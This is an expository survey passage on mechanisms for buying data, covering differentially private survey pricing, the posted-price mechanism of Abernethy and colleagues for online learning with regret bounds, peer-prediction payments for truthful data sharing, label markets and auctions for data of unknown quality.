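Computer scientists usually measure the privacy loss with differential privacy. A procedure is ε-differentially private for a person if changing that person's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. A common model sets a person's cost at v × ε, where only that person knows v. In this setting, Ghosh and Roth proved in 2011 that if costs may depend on the data in any way, no mechanism that asks people for their costs can both compensate everyone for their privacy loss and produce a useful estimate. Ligett and Roth (2018)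 describe this result in *Take it or Leave it*.

Intuitively, someone with an enormous v will take part only if their answers, including their stated cost, have no effect on the result. The analyst has to guarantee this before knowing who has an enormous v, so nobody's answers can have any effect. If costs have a known limit, the analyst can instead pay everyone that limit without asking for their costs, but this is the expensive fixed price that these surveys were meant to avoid.

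Ligett and Roth drop the question about costs. Their surveyor offers every passer-by on a street corner the same price. If too few accept, the surveyor raises the price by a fixed percentage and starts again with new people, stopping when nearly everyone accepts. For an error of at most 0.1, each round takes on the order of 10,000 people, and about 99% must accept in the last round. The estimate uses only the records from that round. Random noise in the acceptance count that the surveyor uses and in the final estimate hides individual decisions.

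The total cost is close to that of a surveyor who knows everyone's costs but must also offer a single price. The comparison leaves out the savings from paying people with lower costs less, which Chen and Zheng's design aims to achieve. Ligett and Roth also weaken individual rationality. Passers-by cannot avoid the offer, and those who refuse may reveal something about themselves without being paid. Ligett and Roth argue that real street surveys work this way, and that the impossibility result makes some such concession necessary.

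Other designs restrict how costs and data may be related. Fleischer and Lyu, at about the same time, assume that the buyer knows the relationship exactly. *A Survey of Data Pricing for Data Marketplaces* (2023) explains that the buyer can use this knowledge to set offers that everyone is equally likely to accept, so that acceptance reveals nothing. Fallah and colleagues, in *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (2022), assume that people's data and their concern for privacy are independent. A person's stated cost then reveals nothing about their data, but the assumption also removes the selection bias that made the problem difficult.

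In *Optimal Data Acquisition with Privacy-Aware Agents* (2022), Cummings and colleagues study two kinds of privacy-aware people. Some weigh their privacy loss against the benefit they get from the result, and others accept privacy loss only up to a limit. The analyst already knows these preferences, so no one has to reveal them.

Liao and colleagues account for privacy loss when setting payments. In their model, people who join bear a privacy cost even if the analyst does not use their records. People who stay away also bear a cost, though a smaller one, because other people's data reveal something about them. Since staying away does not fully protect anyone, the analyst can attract people for less than their full cost, and some may end up worse off than if the survey had never taken place. The model also assumes that the share of 1s never falls as cost rises, as when people with higher incomes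 ask more for their income data. This assumption fixes the direction of the link between cost and data but not its strength. The analyst must still know the cost distribution.

In *Private Estimation when Data and Privacy Demands are Correlated* (2024), people set limits on their privacy loss instead of naming prices, and the error bound depends on how strongly those limits are linked to their data. The analyst can add less noise to the estimate by giving less weight to people with strict limits. If the limits may depend on the data in any way, the bound has to include the full bias that unequal weights could cause. If the link is weak, the bound can use ordinary sampling error in place of that bias wherever the sampling error is smaller.

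## Pricing data by its value to a learning algorithm

The square-root rule for surveys treats all records alike, but an analyst who is training a predictor can often tell in advance which records matter most. If the predictor already recognises a certain kind of image, another one will hardly change it and is worth little. Abernethy and colleagues therefore base the price offered for each record on the record itself and on what the predictor has learned from earlier purchases.

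T data holders arrive one at a time. Their records are independent draws from one distribution, and their costs lie between 0 and 1. The analyst has an expected budget B. A loss function measures how wrong a predictor is on a record, and the analyst wants a predictor whose average loss on new records is close to that of the best predictor in some class, such as all linear classifiers.

### Learning from one record at a time

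The mechanism runs on top of an online learning algorithm, which updates its predictor after every record. The paper covers the follow-the-regularized-leader family of algorithms, which choose the predictor that minimizes the total loss on the records so far plus a penalty that keeps the predictor from changing too abruptly. One of these algorithms, online gradient descent, computes how the loss on the latest record would change with each of the predictor's parameters (the gradient), then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

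The paper calls the size of this gradient Δ and scales losses so that Δ never exceeds 1. A record that the predictor gets badly wrong usually has a large Δ and causes a large update, while a record with a Δ of 0 causes no update.

Regret is the algorithm's total loss over the T records minus the total loss of the best fixed predictor chosen in hindsight. An algorithm that sees every record has regret of order √T, so its regret per record shrinks towards zero as T grows.

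Low regret also yields a good final predictor, by a standard argument called online-to-batch conversion. The algorithm chose each predictor before it saw the next record, so the loss on that record is a fair test of that predictor. The analyst outputs the average of all T predictors. If the loss is convex, this averaged predictor does at least as well on new records as the individual predictors do on average. Its expected loss therefore exceeds that of the best predictor by at most the expected regret divided by T.

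### One round of buying

Each round has four steps:

1. The analyst posts a rule that gives a price for every possible record. The prices are random, with Pr[price ≥ c] = min(1, Δ/(K√c)).
2. The data holder looks up the price of their own record and accepts if it covers their cost.
3. After a sale, the analyst pays the posted price, learns the record and the cost, and updates the predictor with the record's inverse-weighted loss.
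4. After a refusal, the predictor stays as it is.

This is the square-root rule, with Δ measuring how much a record matters. A larger K makes every purchase less likely, so the analyst spends less freely. With the ideal K, the budget runs out just as the last data holder leaves.

Suppose Δ = 0.5 and K = 2. The analyst's price covers a cost of 0.25 with probability 0.5/(2 × 0.5) = 0.5, and the record counts twice if bought. The price covers a cost of 1 with probability 0.25, and the record then counts four times. The price is never below 1/16, so anyone with a lower cost is certain to sell. If the record's Δ were 1 instead, a holder with a cost of 0.25 would also be certain to sell.

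The analyst draws the price without knowing the cost and often pays far more than necessary. In the example with Δ = 0.5, a holder with a cost of 0.25 who sells receives 0.75 on average.

### Why learning can be cheap

With the learning algorithm's step size chosen well, regret is at most of the order of the square root of

sum of Δ²/A,

where A is the purchase probability. Inserting the pricing rule turns this sum into K × (sum of Δ√c). Abernethy and colleagues call the average of Δ√c over all arrivals γ, so the sum equals K × T × γ. The quantity γ measures how expensive it is to learn from these data holders, and it is small if the records with a large Δ tend to have low costs.

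Suppose half the records have Δ = 1 and half have Δ = 0, while half the data holders have a cost of 0.01 and half have a cost of 1. The average cost is about 0.5 however costs and records are matched, but γ varies. It is 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05 if the informative records (Δ = 1) are the cheap ones, 0.5 if they are the expensive ones, and 0.275 if costs and records are unrelated. In a real run, Δ changes as the predictor improves, so γ depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the data.

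The budget determines K. An analyst who could pay each seller exactly their cost would spend about Tγ/K in total, which allows K = Tγ/B and gives regret of order Tγ/√B. But the analyst has to pay the posted price, and expected spending can then reach 2Tγmax/K, where γmax is the average of Δ alone, or what γ would be if every cost were 1. K must be larger, and the final predictor's expected loss exceeds the best predictor's by an amount of order

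√(γ × γmax/B).

Since γmax is at most 1, this is no more than √(γ/B), the simpler bound the paper gives as its main result. Both bounds apply while the budget is the binding limit. With a larger budget, the excess loss is of order 1/√T, the same guarantee as when every record is free.

In the example, γmax is 0.5 whichever records are cheap. An analyst therefore needs ten times the budget to get the same guarantee when the informative records are expensive as when they are cheap. Even in the worst case, a small share of the data can be enough. If every record costs 1 and a million people arrive, a budget of 10,000 buys about 1% of the records, and the excess loss is of order 0.01.

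### A gap between the bounds

Abernethy and colleagues use a coin-flipping example to find out how much better any mechanism could do. An analyst has to predict the flips of a coin whose chance of heads is either ½ + ε or ½ − ε, and pays 1 to see a flip. It takes about 1/ε² flips to tell which way the coin is biased, and the analyst can afford about B. If ε is around 1/√B, the analyst cannot reliably tell which side is more likely, so the regret is of order T/√B. Mixing in free, uninformative records extends the argument to any value of γ, so no mechanism can guarantee regret below the order of Tγ/√B.

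The mechanism's regret bound is higher by a factor of √(γmax/γ). In the coin problem, every useful record has the maximum cost, so γ equals γmax and the two bounds are equal. They differ when informative records cost much less than the maximum. When informative records are cheap in the example above, the factor is about 3.2.

Abernethy and colleagues call this factor a "price of strategic behavior" because it comes from paying posted prices instead of true costs. The factor may not be a real effect of strategic behavior, though. The proof of the lower bound lets the analyst pay sellers only their cost, so the true limit for posted prices may be higher. A different distribution of prices might also lower the mechanism's regret. In 2015 they called closing the gap their most immediate open problem, and it appears to still be open.

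### The digit experiment and the theorem's limits

The full version of the paper includes a small experiment in which a linear classifier separated images of handwritten 8s and 9s from 1s and 4s. There were 8,503 training examples, and the classifier trained on a random half of the dataset and was tested on the other half. The baseline was a buyer who offered everyone the maximum price of 1 until the money ran out. Everyone accepts that price, so this buyer gets a small but unbiased sample of early arrivals.

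In one comparison, costs were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and were unrelated to the digits. In another, a fifth of the records had a cost of 1 and the rest were free. The expensive records were either chosen independently of the digits or limited to some of the 4s and 9s, and the second case gives a larger γ. The link between costs and digits did not affect the rival's performance, because it paid 1 for every record. The paper reports error rates only as curves.

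The experiment shows how the mechanism can run in practice, but it does not test the theorem, because the theorem assumes a rough estimate of γ from the start. In the experiment, the analyst started with K = 0 and adjusted it during the run by estimating γ from the records bought so far. An analyst who knows only the average cost μ still has a guarantee, but it weakens to order μ^(1/4)/√B. If the estimate is too high, the analyst buys too little, and if it is too low, the analyst may overspend.

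The theorem also requires convex losses, which rules out neural networks. With neural networks, averaging the predictors from different rounds may not give a good predictor, and the regret bound does not apply.

### Learning the seller's true cost

The analyst needs each seller's true cost to calculate the weight, but a seller who has accepted the price still has no reason to state it. In the example with Δ = 0.5, if a seller with a cost of 0.25 claims a cost of 1, their record counts four times instead of twice.

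Abernethy and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is a trusted third party, such as the hospital that holds a patient's records. The patient tells the hospital their cost. If the analyst's price is at least that high, the hospital gives the analyst the record and the cost. Patients who overstate their cost may miss a sale they wanted, and those who understate it may have to sell at a loss. The hospital can also confirm that the record is genuine.

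The second remedy replaces the hospital with cryptography. Before seeing the price, the data holder sends a hash of their cost, a code that hides the number but prevents them from changing it later. If they sell, they reveal the cost and the analyst checks it against the hash. Someone who committed to too high a cost cannot accept a price below it. Committing to too low a cost is risky only if the data holder must sell whenever the price reaches that cost, so the scheme needs that rule as well.

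### When data holders can fake the record

Prices that depend on the record make faking more tempting, because the analyst offers the most for records that the predictor gets most wrong. A data holder who relabels a clear picture of an 8 as a 4 could turn a nearly worthless record into one that earns a high price, and the false label would push the predictor in the wrong direction.

An analyst who cannot check records directly can compare them with what other people submit, an approach called peer prediction. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) relates peer prediction to buying data from people who care about their privacy. In *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (2020), Chen, Shen and Zheng apply it to whole datasets and drop the assumption that data holders cannot fake their data.

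The analyst wants to learn some unknown θ and has no test data. Each data holder's payment depends on the mutual information between their dataset and everyone else's, which measures how much one reveals about the other. For two datasets D₁ and D₂, the calculation starts from the score

sum over θ of p(θ|D₁) × p(θ|D₂)/p(θ),

where p(θ) is the analyst's belief before seeing any data and p(θ|D) the belief after seeing D. Mutual information is the average of the logarithm of this score.

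Suppose θ has two equally likely values, and each of two datasets points to the right one 80% of the time. The score is 1.36 if the reports agree and 0.64 if they disagree. If the other person is honest, the average logarithm of the score is about 0.07 for an honest report, −0.07 for a report chosen by coin toss and −0.21 for a report of the opposite. Manipulating a dataset cannot make it more informative about the others, so honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

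The guarantee requires the analyst to have a prior belief about θ and a model of how θ generates the data, and the datasets must be related only through θ. The mechanism keeps payments non-negative and within the budget for all distributions if the analyst buys repeatedly, but only for some if the analyst buys once. "Individually rational" here means only that payments are never negative. Data providers do not report their private costs, and a payment may be less than those costs.

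Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, point out that the 2020 mechanism requires θ to have finitely many values or the data to follow a restricted family of distributions. It is also unclear whether the mechanism works if people can invent extra data points. Their alternative picks a random value from the other participants' data and computes the share of the remaining values that lies below it. It then predicts that share from the participant's own submission and pays a smaller reward when the squared error is larger. The prediction is best when the submitted data is genuine, and it improves as the participant submits more genuine data.

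This version still needs a prior. A simpler version does not, but it makes honesty only approximately the best strategy, and the approximation improves as people submit more data. In experiments with text and images, participants who padded their datasets with output from language models or image generators did worse than honest ones.

*Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Keran Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) shows that checking data against other people's also costs money. In its model, a broker who knows everyone's cost buys samples from a normal distribution to estimate its mean. If the cheapest contributor supplied everything, nobody could tell whether the data were real, so the broker buys a single sample from the second-cheapest contributor and lowers payments if the two reported means differ. The check costs the difference between the two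 contributors' costs per sample, and no mechanism can avoid this loss in equilibrium. No useful mechanism can make honesty the best strategy whatever the others do, because if the others collect no data, a contributor can invent a dataset for free.

These mechanisms suit organisations that hold many samples from the same source better than patients with one record each. If costs depend on the data, honest people with unusual records may be the ones who ask for more money. When each person has only one record, there is little to compare it with except other people's records, and that comparison could penalise honest people for being unusual.

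### Markets for labels

In the 2015 mechanism, a data holder sells a complete record. In *How to Purchase Labels?*, Huang and Pinson (2025) study a buyer who has the features and needs only the labels. An estate agency, for example, may know the size and location of many houses but not their sale prices. Without the label, the buyer cannot compute Δ, which depends on how wrong the prediction is, so it looks for houses where the prediction is most uncertain. One method estimates this uncertainty from the features of the houses already in the training data. Another trains several models on resampled data and checks how much their predictions differ.

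Huang and Pinson compare paying each seller's asking price with paying in proportion to how much the label improved the model. On house prices in New Taipei City, these two methods, both uncertainty-based, needed 11 and 10 labels to reduce the variance of the estimates by about 20%. Buying at random took 20 labels, and buying the cheapest first took 30. At the asking prices, the two methods cost £4.56 and £3.89, compared with £10.08 for random buying. Huang and Pinson generated these asking prices from each house's distance to public transport, so the savings are weak evidence about real sellers.

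The advantage did not appear in every test. In forecasting a building's energy use, with 40 labels at £30 each, random buying cut the error by 12.7%, compared with 11.1% and 11.4% for the other two methods.

The design lacks most of the 2015 guarantees. It has no bound on regret and does not correct for labels that are too expensive to buy. Huang and Pinson argue that sellers have no reason to misstate their price, because a higher price makes a sale less likely. But a seller who receives exactly what they ask can still gain by asking for somewhat more than their cost. Paying by improvement avoids this problem but creates another, because the buyer sees the label before setting the price and pays nothing if the label did not help.

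### Auctions for data of unknown quality

*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* studies competing suppliers rather than individuals. Each supplier can provide many samples for estimating the same quantity, and has a private cost per sample and a private quality, measured by the variance V of one sample. The buyer scores each supplier by price × V, the price of a unit of information, and buys everything from the one with the lowest score. Suppose one supplier asks $1 for samples with a variance of 4, and another asks $3 for samples with a variance of 1. The second wins because its score is 3 and the first's is 4. It receives $4 per sample, the price at which their scores would be equal.

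The quality the winner claims affects how many samples they must deliver, but not their total payment. If the second supplier claimed a variance of 0.5, they would receive $8 per sample and deliver half as many. To discourage this, the buyer estimates the variance from the delivered data and pays nothing if the estimate is clearly higher than the claim.

The test has to be lenient, because a buyer who compared the measured variance directly with the claim would reject an honest supplier about half the time. In simulations with human labels for images, suppliers did best by exaggerating as much as possible when there was no test. Under a lenient test, their best claim was close to the truth, while under a strict one it was well below their true quality. As the number of samples grows, it becomes nearly optimal for the supplier to report almost honestly, claiming slightly lower quality than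 the truth and asking a slightly higher price to cover the risk of failing the test.

The auction therefore does not assume that the buyer knows the quality of the data in advance. But the test measures only how noisy the data are, so it cannot detect the bias that comes from favouring cheap suppliers. Buying from several suppliers could guard against such biases, but the paper leaves this to future work.
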